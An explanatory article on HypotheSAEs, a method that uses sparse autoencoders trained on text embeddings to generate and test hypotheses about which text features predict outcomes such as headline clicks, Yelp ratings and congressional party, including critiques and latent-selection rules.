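# Finding Text Features That Predict an Outcome with Sparse Autoencoders

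## From labelled texts to hypotheses

Hypothesis generation from text starts with a collection of texts that each have an outcome, such as restaurant reviews with star ratings, or clinical notes with a record of whether each patient later developed cancer. The task is to find which properties of the texts are associated with a higher or lower outcome and to describe them in plain language. An analyst supplies the texts and outcomes, chooses how many descriptions to ask for, and gets back a list of phrases such as "mentions issues related to food safety". Any text either fits a description or does not. A description becomes a hypothesis when it is combined with a claim about the outcome, for example that reviews mentioning food safety issues have lower ratings.

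*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses the term for AI methods that systematically generate and measure interpretable features of unstructured data, and lists sparse autoencoders among the tools researchers have recently applied to social science questions. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a large set of internal units, only a few of which are active at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a complete pipeline built around one, HypotheSAEs, and tests it on headlines, restaurant reviews and political speeches.

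The hypotheses are about which text features predict an outcome. If speeches that criticise tax breaks for the wealthy come mostly from Democrats, the criticism helps an analyst guess the speaker's party, whatever the reason for the link. Whether a feature causes the outcome is a separate question, and of the three datasets only the headlines come from an experiment.

### The three datasets

Upworthy, a US publisher that drew 80 million unique viewers in November 2013, ran a randomised trial for every article it published. Its editors wrote several "packages" for an article, each a headline with an image, and the site showed each visitor one at random and counted the clicks. An article usually had four or five packages (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025, *When curiosity gaps backfire*). Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021), in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, released the records of 32,487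 such experiments, covering January 2013 to April 2015. The records came out of a partnership between academics and former Upworthy staff (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023, *Linguistic effects on news headline success*).

Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) reported in *Author Correction* that a caching problem on the website had probably interfered with random assignment between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014, which may affect 7,004 of the archive's tests (22%). The team added a column that marks the doubtful tests and, according to the notice on the Upworthy Research Archive (2024) site, alerted seven groups of scientists who had published causal findings from the data. Those groups re-ran their analyses.

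Movva and colleagues removed about 28,000 rows from the faulty period. They then grouped the headlines by test, which gave 14,128 tests with at least two headlines, and kept the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates from each test. The outcome is which of the two had the higher click rate. Choosing the extremes sharpens the contrast, though some headlines will have had the highest rate by luck. Because the headlines are grouped only by test, the two in a pair may also have run with different images, which are not part of the pipeline's input. Upworthy sometimes used the same headline in several experiments, so Movva and colleagues made sure that no headline appeared in both the training texts and the held-out texts used for the final test.

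The reviews come from the Yelp Open Dataset, which Yelp publishes for personal and educational use. When Yelp (2017) announced the dataset, it held almost 5 million reviews of more than 150,000 businesses in 12 metropolitan areas. It has since grown, and the copy that Movva and colleagues downloaded has 4.72 million reviews of restaurants alone. They drew a random sample of 220,000. The outcome is the reviewer's rating from 1 to 5 stars.

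The speeches are from the 109th US Congress (January 2005 to January 2007), and the transcripts come from Gentzkow and Shapiro's 2010 study of slant in daily newspapers. The outcome is the speaker's party (1 for Republican, 0 for Democrat), and 51.7% of the texts are Republican. Movva and colleagues dropped speeches of fewer than 250 characters, cut long ones into chunks of ten sentences and kept at most the first five chunks of each, so that a few very long speeches would not dominate. They put all the chunks of a speech in the same split so that no model would be evaluated on a speech it had partly trained on.

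| Dataset | One item | Outcome | Training | Validation | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | two headlines for one article | which had the higher click rate | 8,800 | 1,000 | 4,400 |
| Yelp | a restaurant review | 1 to 5 stars | 200,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Congress | up to ten sentences of a speech | party | 114,000 | 16,000 | 12,000 |

The analyst uses the training texts to build the autoencoder and select features, and the validation texts to choose settings, such as the size of the autoencoder. The analyst uses the held-out texts only for the final test. A search through thousands of candidate features will find some that fit the training texts by chance, and without held-out texts the analyst could not tell these from real patterns.

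### Measuring how well a description predicts

The simplest measure is the separation score. It is the mean outcome of the texts that fit a description minus the mean outcome of the texts that do not:

S = E[Y | fits] − E[Y | does not fit]

Suppose there are 1,000 speeches, and 200 of them criticise tax breaks for the wealthy. Republicans gave 40 of those 200, so the mean outcome among them is 0.20. Republicans gave 480 of the other 800, a mean of 0.60. The separation score is 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40, and the minus sign means that a speech with this criticism is more likely to be by a Democrat than one without it. Movva and colleagues take the absolute value in their theory section but keep the sign in their results, which is more useful to a reader. For star ratings, the score is in stars. Yelp reviews that mention food poisoning average 2.32 stars lower than reviews that do not.

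A description with a large separation score can still predict the outcome poorly, because the score doesn't depend on how many texts fit the description. Two other measures take this number into account.

For an outcome with two values, the usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the model is a single yes-or-no description, the AUC is the average of two hit rates, one for each outcome. In the invented example, 480 of the 520 Republican speeches (92%) do not criticise the tax breaks and 160 of the 480 Democratic speeches (33%) do, so the AUC is about 0.63. Movva and colleagues found a real hypothesis, that a speech which "criticizes tax breaks or advantages for the wealthy" comes from a Democrat. Its separation score, −0.44, is larger in size than the invented example's, but its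 AUC is only 0.52. Both figures can hold if roughly 2% of the speech chunks contain such criticism, because a strong clue that rarely occurs raises the AUC only slightly.

For a numerical outcome such as stars, the measure is R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for. Mentions of food poisoning have an R² of 0.02. Reviews that criticise "service, staff, or management" have nearly the same separation score, −2.25, but an R² of 0.61, because bad service is a far more common complaint.

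Readers of a table of hypotheses need both the separation score and R². The separation score helps researchers find rare but telling signs, while R² shows what drives most of the ratings.

### What the simpler methods leave out

Regression needs numbers as input, so most current methods begin with an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers in which a neural network encodes the content of a text. The embedding model that Movva and colleagues use, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, gives 1,536 numbers per text. A regression on those numbers often predicts the outcome well, but its weights are hard to interpret because no single position in the list stands for anything a person could name. Movva, Peng and colleagues still advise users of *HypotheSAEs*, the public code repository for the method, to start by fitting a ridge regression (one that shrinks its coefficients but keeps them all) from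 embeddings to outcome. If it finds no signal on held-out texts, the full pipeline will probably find none either.

Word counts, by contrast, make it easy to see which phrases one party uses more than the other, but someone must still work out what the phrases mean. An earlier study of Congress tied "oil companies" to Democrats, and the phrase alone does not show whether the speakers were praising or attacking the companies. Topic models, which group texts with similar content, produce lists of words or documents that also need interpreting.

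Another approach is to show a language model some texts with high outcomes and some with low ones and ask it what distinguishes them. The answers come in plain language, but the model can take in only a few examples at a time, and many real patterns are too weak to show up in so few. If headlines with some property win 16 percentage points more often than headlines without it, ten headlines with the property will include, on average, only one or two more winners than ten without it, a difference that chance alone often produces. The pattern becomes clear only over thousands of headlines. A language model can instead check each candidate idea against every training text, but this is slow and costs much more. Movva and colleagues estimate that it would take more than $500 and 78 hours for the 200,000 Yelp reviews, compared with about $1 and 20 minutes for their own pipeline.

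Another approach is to train a neural network to predict the outcome and then ask a language model what the network's internal units respond to. Training uses all the data, but the units are often hard to describe in words. A sparse autoencoder is meant to provide internal units, called latents, whose values a regression can use in bulk and that a person can name one by one.

### The pipeline in five steps

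The HypotheSAEs repository lists five steps, illustrated below with a hypothesis from the headline data that references to being surprised or shocked are associated with more clicks.

1. Embed the texts. Each headline becomes a list of 1,536 numbers. One of them is "I Was Surprised At The Largest Buyer Of Elections In My State".

2. Train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings. The outcome plays no part here: the network only has to rebuild each embedding from a few active latents. For the headlines Movva and colleagues trained two autoencoders, one with 256 latents and one with 32, so each headline now has 288 activations, an activation being the value a latent takes on a given text. At most 12 of the 288 are above zero. One of these latents tends to be active on headlines about surprise.

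3. Select the latents that predict the outcome. Because the headlines come in pairs, the pipeline subtracts the second headline's activations from the first's and looks for the differences that predict the winner. It does so with a Lasso, a regression whose penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero. The pipeline adjusts the penalty until 20 latents remain, and the surprise latent is one of them.

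4. Describe each selected latent in words. A language model (GPT-4o in the published experiments) receives ten texts on which the latent is strongly active and ten on which it is weakly active, and has to name a concept that the first ten share and the others lack. In the example that Movva and colleagues print, the strong group includes a headline about people who went to rescue a hurt dog and found "A Big Surprise", and another about a little girl who "Stunned People From Around The World". The weak group has a dare to make one's next bike ride inspiring and a warning about cable packages. The model's answer is "mentions being surprised or shocked". It writes three such candidates for each latent, and the pipeline keeps the one with the highest fidelity, meaning that the texts which fit the words are most nearly the texts which activate the latent.

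5. Test the description on the held-out texts. The latent drops out at this point. A second language model, the annotator (GPT-4o-mini in the experiments), goes through the held-out headlines and marks whether each one fits the description, and only those marks enter the calculation. A description that misstates its latent therefore gets no help from the latent's own predictive power.

In the final results, the surprise hypothesis appears as "includes a reference to being surprised, shocked, or unprepared". Its separation score on the held-out headlines is 0.16 and its AUC is 0.56, so on its own it is a modest predictor of which headline will win. It remains statistically significant in a regression that includes the other 19 hypotheses. A similar hypothesis, "mentions a surprising or unexpected action or outcome", is also significant in that regression. All 20 hypotheses together reach an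 AUC of 0.69.

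## Training the sparse autoencoder on text embeddings

The second step of the pipeline turns each text's embedding into activations of latents. Most earlier work trained sparse autoencoders on the values that a language model computes internally for each token (a word or part of a word). In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) were among the first to train them on embeddings of whole texts. They embedded the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 computer science papers with the OpenAI model that Movva and colleagues later used, and trained a separate autoencoder on each collection. They wanted to improve search by letting a user turn one latent up or down in a query's embedding to move the results towards or away from a topic. The abstracts had no outcome attached. Movva and colleagues also trained their autoencoder without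 an outcome and brought it in afterwards.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Call the embedding of one text e. The encoder computes the activations z from it, and the decoder computes a reconstruction ê from the activations:

z = ReLU(TopK(W(e − b) + c))

ê = Vz + b

W has one row of 1,536 weights for each latent. Multiplying W by the embedding gives each latent a score, which is high when the embedding points in the same direction as the latent's row. Adding c shifts each score by a constant. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. ReLU then sets any remaining negative scores to zero, so a text has at most k active latents. V has one column of 1,536 numbers for each latent. The decoder multiplies each active latent's column by its activation and adds up the results. The encoder subtracts b from the embedding, and the decoder adds it back. Because b starts out as the geometric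 median of the training embeddings, the latents mostly have to account for how a text differs from a typical one.

Suppose an autoencoder has four latents and k is 2, and a text gets the scores 2.1, −0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. The autoencoder keeps only the two highest scores, so the activations are 2.1, 0, 0 and 1.5, even though the third score is positive. The reconstruction is b plus 2.1 times the first column of V plus 1.5 times the fourth.

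The loss is the squared distance between the embedding and its reconstruction:

L = ‖e − ê‖²

Training changes W, V, b and c to make this distance small on average. Movva and colleagues trained on batches of 512 texts for at most 200 passes through the data, and stopped early if the loss on the validation texts had not fallen for five passes. They kept every column of V at length one. Otherwise, halving a latent's activations and doubling the length of its column would leave every reconstruction unchanged, so the size of an activation would mean little.

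The loss has no term for how easy a latent is to describe. The hope is that sparsity will make latents easy to describe. A collection of texts covers many concepts but a single text contains few, so a network that may use only a few latents per text does well if each latent stands for one concept. This often works in practice, but it is not guaranteed. Another way to get sparsity is to replace TopK with a loss penalty on the sum of the activations. O'Neill and colleagues preferred TopK because the penalty makes activations systematically too small.

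TopK has a drawback of its own. Training adjusts only the latents that contribute to a reconstruction, so a latent that never makes the top k never changes, and it stays useless. Researchers call such latents dead. Both teams add an auxiliary loss, a technique from earlier work on language models, to revive them. It takes the part of the embedding that the active latents failed to reconstruct, e − ê, and has the highest-scoring dead latents try to reconstruct that:

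L_aux = ‖Vz_aux − (e − ê)‖²

Here z_aux contains the activations of up to 2k dead latents and zeros elsewhere. The full loss is L + L_aux/32, so the main reconstruction term dominates. In HypotheSAEs, a latent counts as dead once TopK has not selected it for 256 consecutive batches, about two thirds of one pass through the 200,000 Yelp reviews. O'Neill and colleagues waited one full pass before counting a latent as dead, and none of their autoencoders had dead latents at the end of training.

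### Where the outcome enters

Neither loss includes the outcome, so the autoencoder for the Yelp reviews trains without star ratings, and the one for the speeches trains without party labels. For the headlines, Movva and colleagues trained on each distinct headline separately, not on pairs.

The latents therefore describe the texts in general, including much that has no bearing on the outcome. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) list examples in *Position*, most of which will never become hypotheses. The headline latents include ones for cats and the film industry, and the speech latents include ones for the Postal Service, North Dakota, and people named Katie or Kathryn.

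Because the autoencoder is trained without the outcome, its latents cannot overfit to chance patterns in the outcomes of the training texts, as the features of a network trained to predict the outcome can. However, the autoencoder learns the latents that most help it reconstruct embeddings. A property can predict clicks well but change the embedding so little that no latent represents it. The later steps cannot recover such a property because they only select from existing latents.

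The analyst does use the outcome to choose the settings, the most important of which are M, the number of latents, and k, the number that may be active on one text. Movva and colleagues tried combinations of M and k, both powers of two. For each combination, they fitted a Lasso that kept exactly as many latents as they wanted hypotheses (20 for the headlines, reviews and speeches). They measured how well it predicted the outcomes of the validation texts, by R² for Yelp and AUC for the other datasets, and used the combination with the best result.

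So the outcome influences which autoencoder the pipeline uses, but not how any of them is trained. The winning combination of settings will have a somewhat inflated validation score, because it is the best of several tries. The held-out texts played no part in the choice, so the final test score does not have this bias. An analyst who reuses an autoencoder for a second outcome on the same texts also reuses settings tuned for the first, and may want to run the search again.

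### How M and k set the level of detail

Movva and colleagues use restaurant reviews to illustrate the effects of M and k. With M = 16 and k = 4, an autoencoder might learn a single latent that is active whenever a review mentions price. With M = 32 and k = 4, it might learn one latent for high prices and another for low prices. With M = 32 and k = 8, it might learn a more niche feature, such as the number of exclamation marks. They did not report running this example, but it illustrates the general pattern. Raising either M or k produces narrower latents and increases the risk that some are redundant or impossible to describe.

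The table below gives the final settings. Besides the three real datasets, it includes two test collections, Wikipedia articles and congressional bills, in which the outcome is whether a text belongs to one of a few chosen topics. The last column is k divided by M, the largest share of texts on which an average latent can be active.

| Dataset | M | k | Average share of texts per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
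| Wikipedia, 5 topics | 32 | 4 | 12.5% |
| Wikipedia, 15 topics | 64 | 4 | 6.3% |
| Bills | 64 | 4 | 6.3% |
| Headlines, first autoencoder | 256 | 8 | 3.1% |
| Headlines, second autoencoder | 32 | 4 | 12.5% |
| Yelp | 1,024 | 32 | 3.1% |
| Congress | 4,096 | 32 | 0.8% |

An average latent in the Congress autoencoder is active on about 890 of the 114,000 speech chunks in training, or fewer than 1 in 100. With the same settings on 1,000 texts, an average latent would be active on about eight, too few to show a link with the outcome. In the code repository, Movva and colleagues therefore recommend choosing M by dataset size: 64 latents for about 1,000 texts, 256 for 10,000 and 1,024 for 100,000. They say k should depend on the length and complexity of each text, and suggest 4 for the smallest of these datasets and 8 for the other two. The published Yelp and Congress runs used a k of 32, four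 times the larger suggested value, so these values are only a starting point.

These autoencoders are very small compared with those trained on language models, which can have around ten million latents. O'Neill and colleagues used two to nine times as many latents as the embedding has dimensions, but of these autoencoders only the Congress one has more latents than dimensions. Movva and colleagues could keep M small because they wanted features of one kind of text, while an autoencoder for a general language model has to cover all of language. On the headlines, the latents predict the winner less well than the embeddings do. A larger autoencoder did not raise the AUC, perhaps because there are too few headlines to train more latents.

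### Feature splitting

O'Neill and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger autoencoder by matching each latent in the larger one to the most similar latent in the smaller one. They measured similarity by the cosine similarity between the latents' columns of V, which is 1 when two columns point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A broad latent in the small autoencoder often corresponds to several latents in the large one, each active on a narrower subtopic. Researchers had already seen this pattern, called feature splitting, in autoencoders trained on language models. O'Neill and colleagues also found families of latents within a single autoencoder, in which a "parent" latent is active on many texts and several "child" latents are active on more specific ones.

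Splitting can turn a broad pattern that would have made one strong predictor into several weaker ones, any of which may then fail to make the final 20. It can also put several pieces of the same pattern on the list, which seems to have happened with the Yelp results. Of the 15 significant hypotheses, six concern bad service or staff behaviour, including "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" and "complains about rude or unprofessional behavior from staff or management". Each of the six still adds something to a regression that includes the others, but a reader who has seen one learns little more from the rest.

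Narrower latents were also harder to describe. To measure this, O'Neill and colleagues had one language model label each latent and a second predict from the label whether the latent would be active on an unseen abstract. The median correlation between predicted and actual activity ranged from 0.85 to 0.98 for astrophysics and from 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science, and it rose as M and k fell. They attribute this to coarser latents being easier for the labeling model to identify.

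The right level of detail depends on the question, and an analyst may want several levels at once. One solution is to train autoencoders of different sizes, concatenate their activations and use the regression to select from all of them. This raised the validation AUC on the headlines, so Movva and colleagues used both autoencoders in the table. However, both autoencoders may contain a latent for the same idea. This may be why the final headline list has two hypotheses about surprise, although a single autoencoder can also produce near-duplicates.

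The repository offers a second solution, a Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the nested Russian dolls. It is a single network whose latents have a fixed order, and it has to reconstruct the embedding several times, each time from a longer stretch of the list. With 1,024 latents and stretches of 64, 256 and 1,024, the loss is the average of three reconstruction errors:

L = (L_64 + L_256 + L_1024) / 3

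The first 64 latents must reconstruct the embedding reasonably well on their own, which pushes them towards broad concepts, and the later latents can fill in details. Without this constraint, a broad latent can split into several narrower ones as M grows. Movva and colleagues say they have not thoroughly tested the version with the constraint, and all their published results come from ordinary top-k autoencoders.

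Another option, batch top-k, lets the number of active latents vary between texts. Ordinary top-k uses the same k for every text, whether it is a four-word headline or a long review. Batch top-k keeps the k × B highest scores across a batch of B texts, so a short text may use fewer than k latents and a complex one more. It also learns a threshold during training. After training, a latent is active on a text if its score exceeds the threshold, and the average number of active latents stays near k. According to the repository, this can give richer and less redundant latents, but the repository includes no comparison on the three datasets.

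### Long documents

Current embedding models can embed long documents, up to about 8,000 tokens, but a language model later has to work out what ten documents have in common, which is harder when they are long. For documents of more than about 500 words, Movva and colleagues recommend either splitting them into chunks of 250 to 500 words, each labelled with the whole document's outcome, or having a language model summarise them first.

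Splitting long documents into chunks and summarising them both have drawbacks. If a single paragraph of a clinical note explains the patient's outcome, every other chunk of that note is labelled with the same outcome but contains nothing that explains it, which makes the link harder to find. Chunks of one document are also not independent. In the Congress data, Movva and colleagues kept only one chunk per speech in the held-out texts, so that long speeches would not count several times in the final test. Summarising keeps one row per document, but the summary leaves out some of the text's properties, and the summarising model will probably drop style, such as exclamation marks, before content.

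### Latents change between training runs

Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds give different autoencoders, and since 2025 several groups have measured how much they differ.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the latents were shared across random seeds. They saw the same problem in three language models and several types of autoencoder. Top-k autoencoders, the type that HypotheSAEs uses, depended more on the seed than autoencoders with a penalty on the activations, even at the same sparsity. They concluded that the latents are a useful way to divide up what the model represents but shouldn't be treated as a complete list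 of its true features.

How many latents two autoencoders share depends on what counts as the same latent. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows Paulo and Belrose's method, counts a latent as paired if its decoder column has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with some decoder column in the other autoencoder. A stricter measure matches the latents one to one, once by their encoder weights and once by their decoder weights. It counts a latent as shared only if both matchings pair it with the same latent and both similarities exceed 0.7.

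Stability also depends on k and the amount of training data. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after training on a billion tokens, about 64% of latents were stable at k = 64, about 56% at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256. At the two lower values of k, stability generally rose with more training data. Six statistics from a single run predicted which latents would be stable with an AUC of 0.869, so an analyst might be able to flag doubtful latents without training a second autoencoder.

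*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) examines the latents that do not recur across training runs. Each had little effect individually, but together they occupied the same region of the space in every run. The runs seem to differ in how they divide that region. To give an invented example, one run might divide complaints about service into rude staff and slow staff, while another divides the same complaints into those about waiters and those about managers. When Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the distinct latents from several runs, they could build a more stable autoencoder that reconstructed its inputs equally well.

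All these figures come from autoencoders trained on language-model activations, and they may not carry over to a 256-latent autoencoder trained on headline embeddings. Its small k might make the latents more stable, but its small training set, with at most 17,600 headlines, might make them less so. An unstable latent does not make a hypothesis false, because the final test uses only the description and the held-out texts. But another run could give a different list of 20 hypotheses, so a property's absence from the list is weak evidence that it does not predict the outcome. An analyst with an extra hour could train the autoencoder with several seeds and let the regression choose among all the latents, as it does with autoencoders of different sizes.

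### Simple baselines detect given concepts better

Two large evaluations from early 2025 also found that latents are worse than much simpler methods at detecting the concepts they stand for.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They ran each text through Google's language model Gemma-2-9B and took the model's internal values at the last token. As baselines, they predicted the answer directly from these values with logistic regression and four other standard methods. For comparison, they passed the values through an autoencoder that Google had already trained, picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the yes texts and the no texts, and fitted a logistic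 regression with a Lasso penalty on those latents. HypotheSAEs selects latents in a similar way.

To compare the two fairly, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method that did best on validation data for each task, with and without the autoencoder method among the options, and compared the test performance. With plenty of balanced data, the autoencoder method did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including it slightly lowered average test performance. They then tried conditions that should favour a method with meaningful inputs: as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, and up to half the training labels flipped at random. Including the autoencoder method did not help on average in any of these conditions.

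It also did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. For example, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French sentences because it was not active on the French phrase.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *AxBench* with a different experiment. They took 500 concepts from the published list of descriptions for Google's autoencoders, so each concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. A language model wrote texts containing each concept. The texts without the concept included some difficult ones that used a related word in a different sense. Wu and colleagues gave each method 144 labelled examples for training and tested it on about 72 new ones, at two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma.

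| How the method detects the concept | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference between the average internal values of texts with and without the concept | 0.942 |
| Logistic regression on the internal values | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model whether the concept is present | 0.929 |
| The latent that best separates the labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| The latent whose description names the concept | 0.695 |

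The result in the last row hurt the reputation of autoencoders most, and much of the gap comes from the descriptions. When Wu and colleagues picked a latent using labelled examples instead of the descriptions, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that the published descriptions lean towards single words and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found something similar in the other half of the benchmark, which tests whether changing a latent changes what a model writes. With supervised selection and labelling of latents, autoencoders came close to LoRA, a standard method of fine-tuning. They call this a partial rebuttal, and it doesn't cover detection, where even the best-chosen latent in the table does only about as well as counting words.

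### The reply: finding concepts nobody has named

Peng and colleagues, the five researchers who developed HypotheSAEs, accept these results but argue that they concern a different task. Both evaluations test whether a method can detect a concept that someone has already named, whereas in hypothesis generation nobody knows which concept to look for and the method has to find it. The concept itself may be familiar. Everybody understands surprise, for example, but a researcher may not know that it predicts clicks.

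Sparse autoencoders should detect known concepts less well than methods that use the model's internal values directly. An autoencoder computes its activations from those values, so it cannot add information, and its imperfect reconstruction loses some. However, most of the methods that detect known concepts better cannot produce a list of candidate concepts, because they need labelled examples of a concept before they can start.

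Their most useful point is that a latent that misses half of the texts containing its concept is a bad detector but can still suggest the concept. That is all the pipeline needs from it, because an annotator then checks the held-out texts for the concept directly. The annotator does the same job as the language model in the third row of the table above, which had an AUC of 0.929. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, a latent separated Italian places from others almost perfectly, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". In HypotheSAEs, such a description would almost certainly fail on the held-out texts, so the analyst would lose a real finding but would not publish a false one.

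The information lost in the autoencoder makes detection of known concepts less accurate, and it also limits which unknown concepts the pipeline can discover. If the autoencoder drops a property, the pipeline cannot propose it, and no later test will show that it is missing, because the final test only catches bad suggestions.

Kantamneni and colleagues also ran a test very like discovery, which Peng and colleagues omit from their summary of that work. In a dataset of texts by people and texts by ChatGPT, one latent distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82 and was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. This led the team to discover that the ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, an unexpected flaw in the data. But when they applied their ordinary logistic regression to 2.8 million tokens of general text, its output was also highest on punctuation,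 so the simpler method would have exposed the same flaw.

The second dataset, CoLA, labels English sentences as grammatical or not. A latent that was active on ungrammatical sentences often disagreed with the labels, and inspection showed that the latent was often right. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences and disagreed with 25% of the labels. Logistic regression again revealed the same kind of labeling error, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabeled sentences, perhaps because the regression was trained on the wrong labels and the latent was learned without labels.

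These two cases suggest that discovery does not in itself require an autoencoder. But both involve one dominant pattern, and a logistic regression gives a single direction that an analyst can interpret by reading the highest-scoring texts. Kantamneni and colleagues note that an autoencoder could in principle do more, because it separates many independent features of different importance. An analyst may therefore not need one to find the main difference between two groups of texts, but has more reason to train one to find twenty distinct differences.

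Peng and colleagues discuss two alternative views. The first is that the important problems all involve known concepts, such as making a model less sycophantic, so success with unknown concepts would not justify more research on autoencoders. They answer that many fields have questions about unknown concepts, for example which symptoms in medical records predict an outcome. This answer seems right for text datasets with outcomes, although a researcher who already suspects that negative headlines get more clicks can skip the autoencoder and have a language model mark negativity in every headline. The second view is that the line between known and unknown concepts is too sharp, because autoencoders may turn out to be good at detecting known concepts too. Peng and colleagues largely agree, and Jørgensen and Hansen's result gives this view some support.

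Both of these views are compatible with the central claim. A more damaging view, which they do not list, is that simple methods may do as well on unknown concepts too. Their evidence against it is mainly their own comparison of HypotheSAEs with other ways of generating hypotheses, so it depends on how fair that comparison was. The two negative evaluations don't settle the matter either, because both used large autoencoders that Google had trained on a language model's activations, and neither tested a small one trained on embeddings of the texts being studied.

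## Selecting the latents that predict the outcome

The trained autoencoder gives the analyst a table with one row per text and one column per latent. For the congressional speeches, the table has 114,000 rows and 4,096 columns, and nearly all the entries are zero. The analyst must then find the few columns worth describing in words. Not every method includes this step. In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, the candidates are the latents of an autoencoder already trained on an outside corpus, with no reference to the outcome.

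### Three selection rules

The HypotheSAEs code offers three ways to score latents. With each, the analyst keeps the H latents with the largest scores, positive or negative, where H is the number of hypotheses wanted.

Correlation is the simplest. The score of a latent is the Pearson correlation between its activations and the outcome across all training texts.

The separation score compares the texts on which a latent is most active with texts on which it is inactive:

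S = E[y | activation among the highest] − E[y | activation = 0]

The usage example in the repository takes the 100 highest. This is the same idea as the separation score of a description, but the activations determine which texts count, and texts with weak activations are excluded from the comparison.

Lasso, which Movva and colleagues used for their published results, fits a single regression with all the latents in it. Write z for the activation of latent m on text i, y for the outcome of text i, and β for the coefficient of latent m. With N texts, Lasso looks for the coefficients that minimise

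(1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σₘ zᵢₘ βₘ)² + λ Σₘ |βₘ|

The first term is the average squared prediction error. The second is a penalty on the size of the coefficients, and λ sets its strength. For an outcome with two values, such as party, a logistic loss replaces the squared error. A very large λ makes every coefficient zero, and smaller values leave more latents with nonzero coefficients. The code finds λ by bisection, raising it when too many coefficients are nonzero and lowering it when too few are, until exactly H are nonzero.

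Lasso and correlation can select different latents when two latents overlap. Suppose an analyst has three latents from restaurant reviews and wants two hypotheses. The numbers in this example are invented, and the analyst has rescaled the activations and ratings to mean zero and variance one.

| Latent | Correlation with rating | Correlation with "rude staff" |
|---|---|---|
| Rude staff | −0.60 | 1 |
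| Angry manager | −0.55 | 0.90 |
| Cold food | −0.30 | 0 |

Selecting by correlation gives "rude staff" and "angry manager", while lasso gives "rude staff" and "cold food". With λ = 0.4, lasso gives a latent a nonzero coefficient only if its correlation with what the other latents leave unexplained is larger in size than λ/2, or 0.2. "Rude staff" passes this threshold, and the penalty shrinks its coefficient from −0.60 to −0.40. That coefficient accounts for 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36 of the 0.55 correlation for "angry manager", leaving 0.19, which is just below the threshold. "Cold food" keeps its full correlation of 0.30 and gets a coefficient of −0.10. In an ordinary regression, "rude staff" and "cold food" together explain 45% of the variation in ratings, compared with 36% for "rude staff" and "angry manager", which is no more than "rude staff" explains alone.

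When two latents are near-duplicates, a small difference between them determines which one Lasso selects, so a different sample of reviews could lead it to select the latent for an angry manager instead of the one for rude staff. Lasso also does not account for whether latents have similar meanings, so it could keep all six service hypotheses on the Yelp list.

Correlation and the separation score differ mainly in how they treat rare latents. For a latent that is simply on or off, the two are linked by

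r = S × √(p(1 − p)) / σ

where p is the share of texts on which the latent is on and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. Suppose σ is 1.3 stars. A latent that is on in 1% of reviews and lowers the average by 2.3 stars has a correlation of −0.18. A latent that is on in 30% of reviews and lowers the average by only 1.2 stars has a correlation of −0.42. The separation score favours the rare latent and correlation favours the common one.

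A separation score based on 100 texts on each side is also noisy. For a yes-or-no outcome split evenly, the difference in rates between two random groups of 100 has a standard deviation of about 0.07. Among 4,096 latents unrelated to the outcome, the largest difference would typically be around 0.25, as big as some of the real differences between the parties. Using more texts per latent reduces the noise, but it also brings in texts where the latent activates more weakly.

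Movva and colleagues note that Lasso is slow for binary outcomes. For large datasets with such outcomes, they suggest treating the outcome as a number and using the squared-error version, which in their experience changes the results little. For an outcome with several categories, the advice in the repository is to run the pipeline once per category, each time comparing that category with all the others. Analysts should also specify the selection rule, because the documentation lists correlation as the default, but the function that runs the whole pipeline defaults to the separation score.

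### How many latents to keep

To measure how much predictive power the selection step loses, Movva and colleagues predicted the outcome from all the latents and then from only the selected 20. For Yelp, the 20 latents did almost as well as all 1,024. For Congress, going from 4,096 latents to 20 caused the only noticeable loss in the entire pipeline. They suggest that 20 features may be too few to capture the difference between the parties or, more optimistically, that the speeches contain more than 20 distinct hypotheses to find.

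The same check works on any dataset and takes almost no extra work. If the full set of latents predicts the outcome much better than the selected ones, H is probably too small. But with a larger H, the analyst pays for more descriptions, and the significance tests on held-out texts become stricter because there are more hypotheses.

### Why selection is cheap

The analyst passes each embedding through the encoder once, which takes little more than a matrix multiplication and gives the activations of all the latents at once. The analyst then scores the latents with ordinary statistics, so selection doesn't require a language model.

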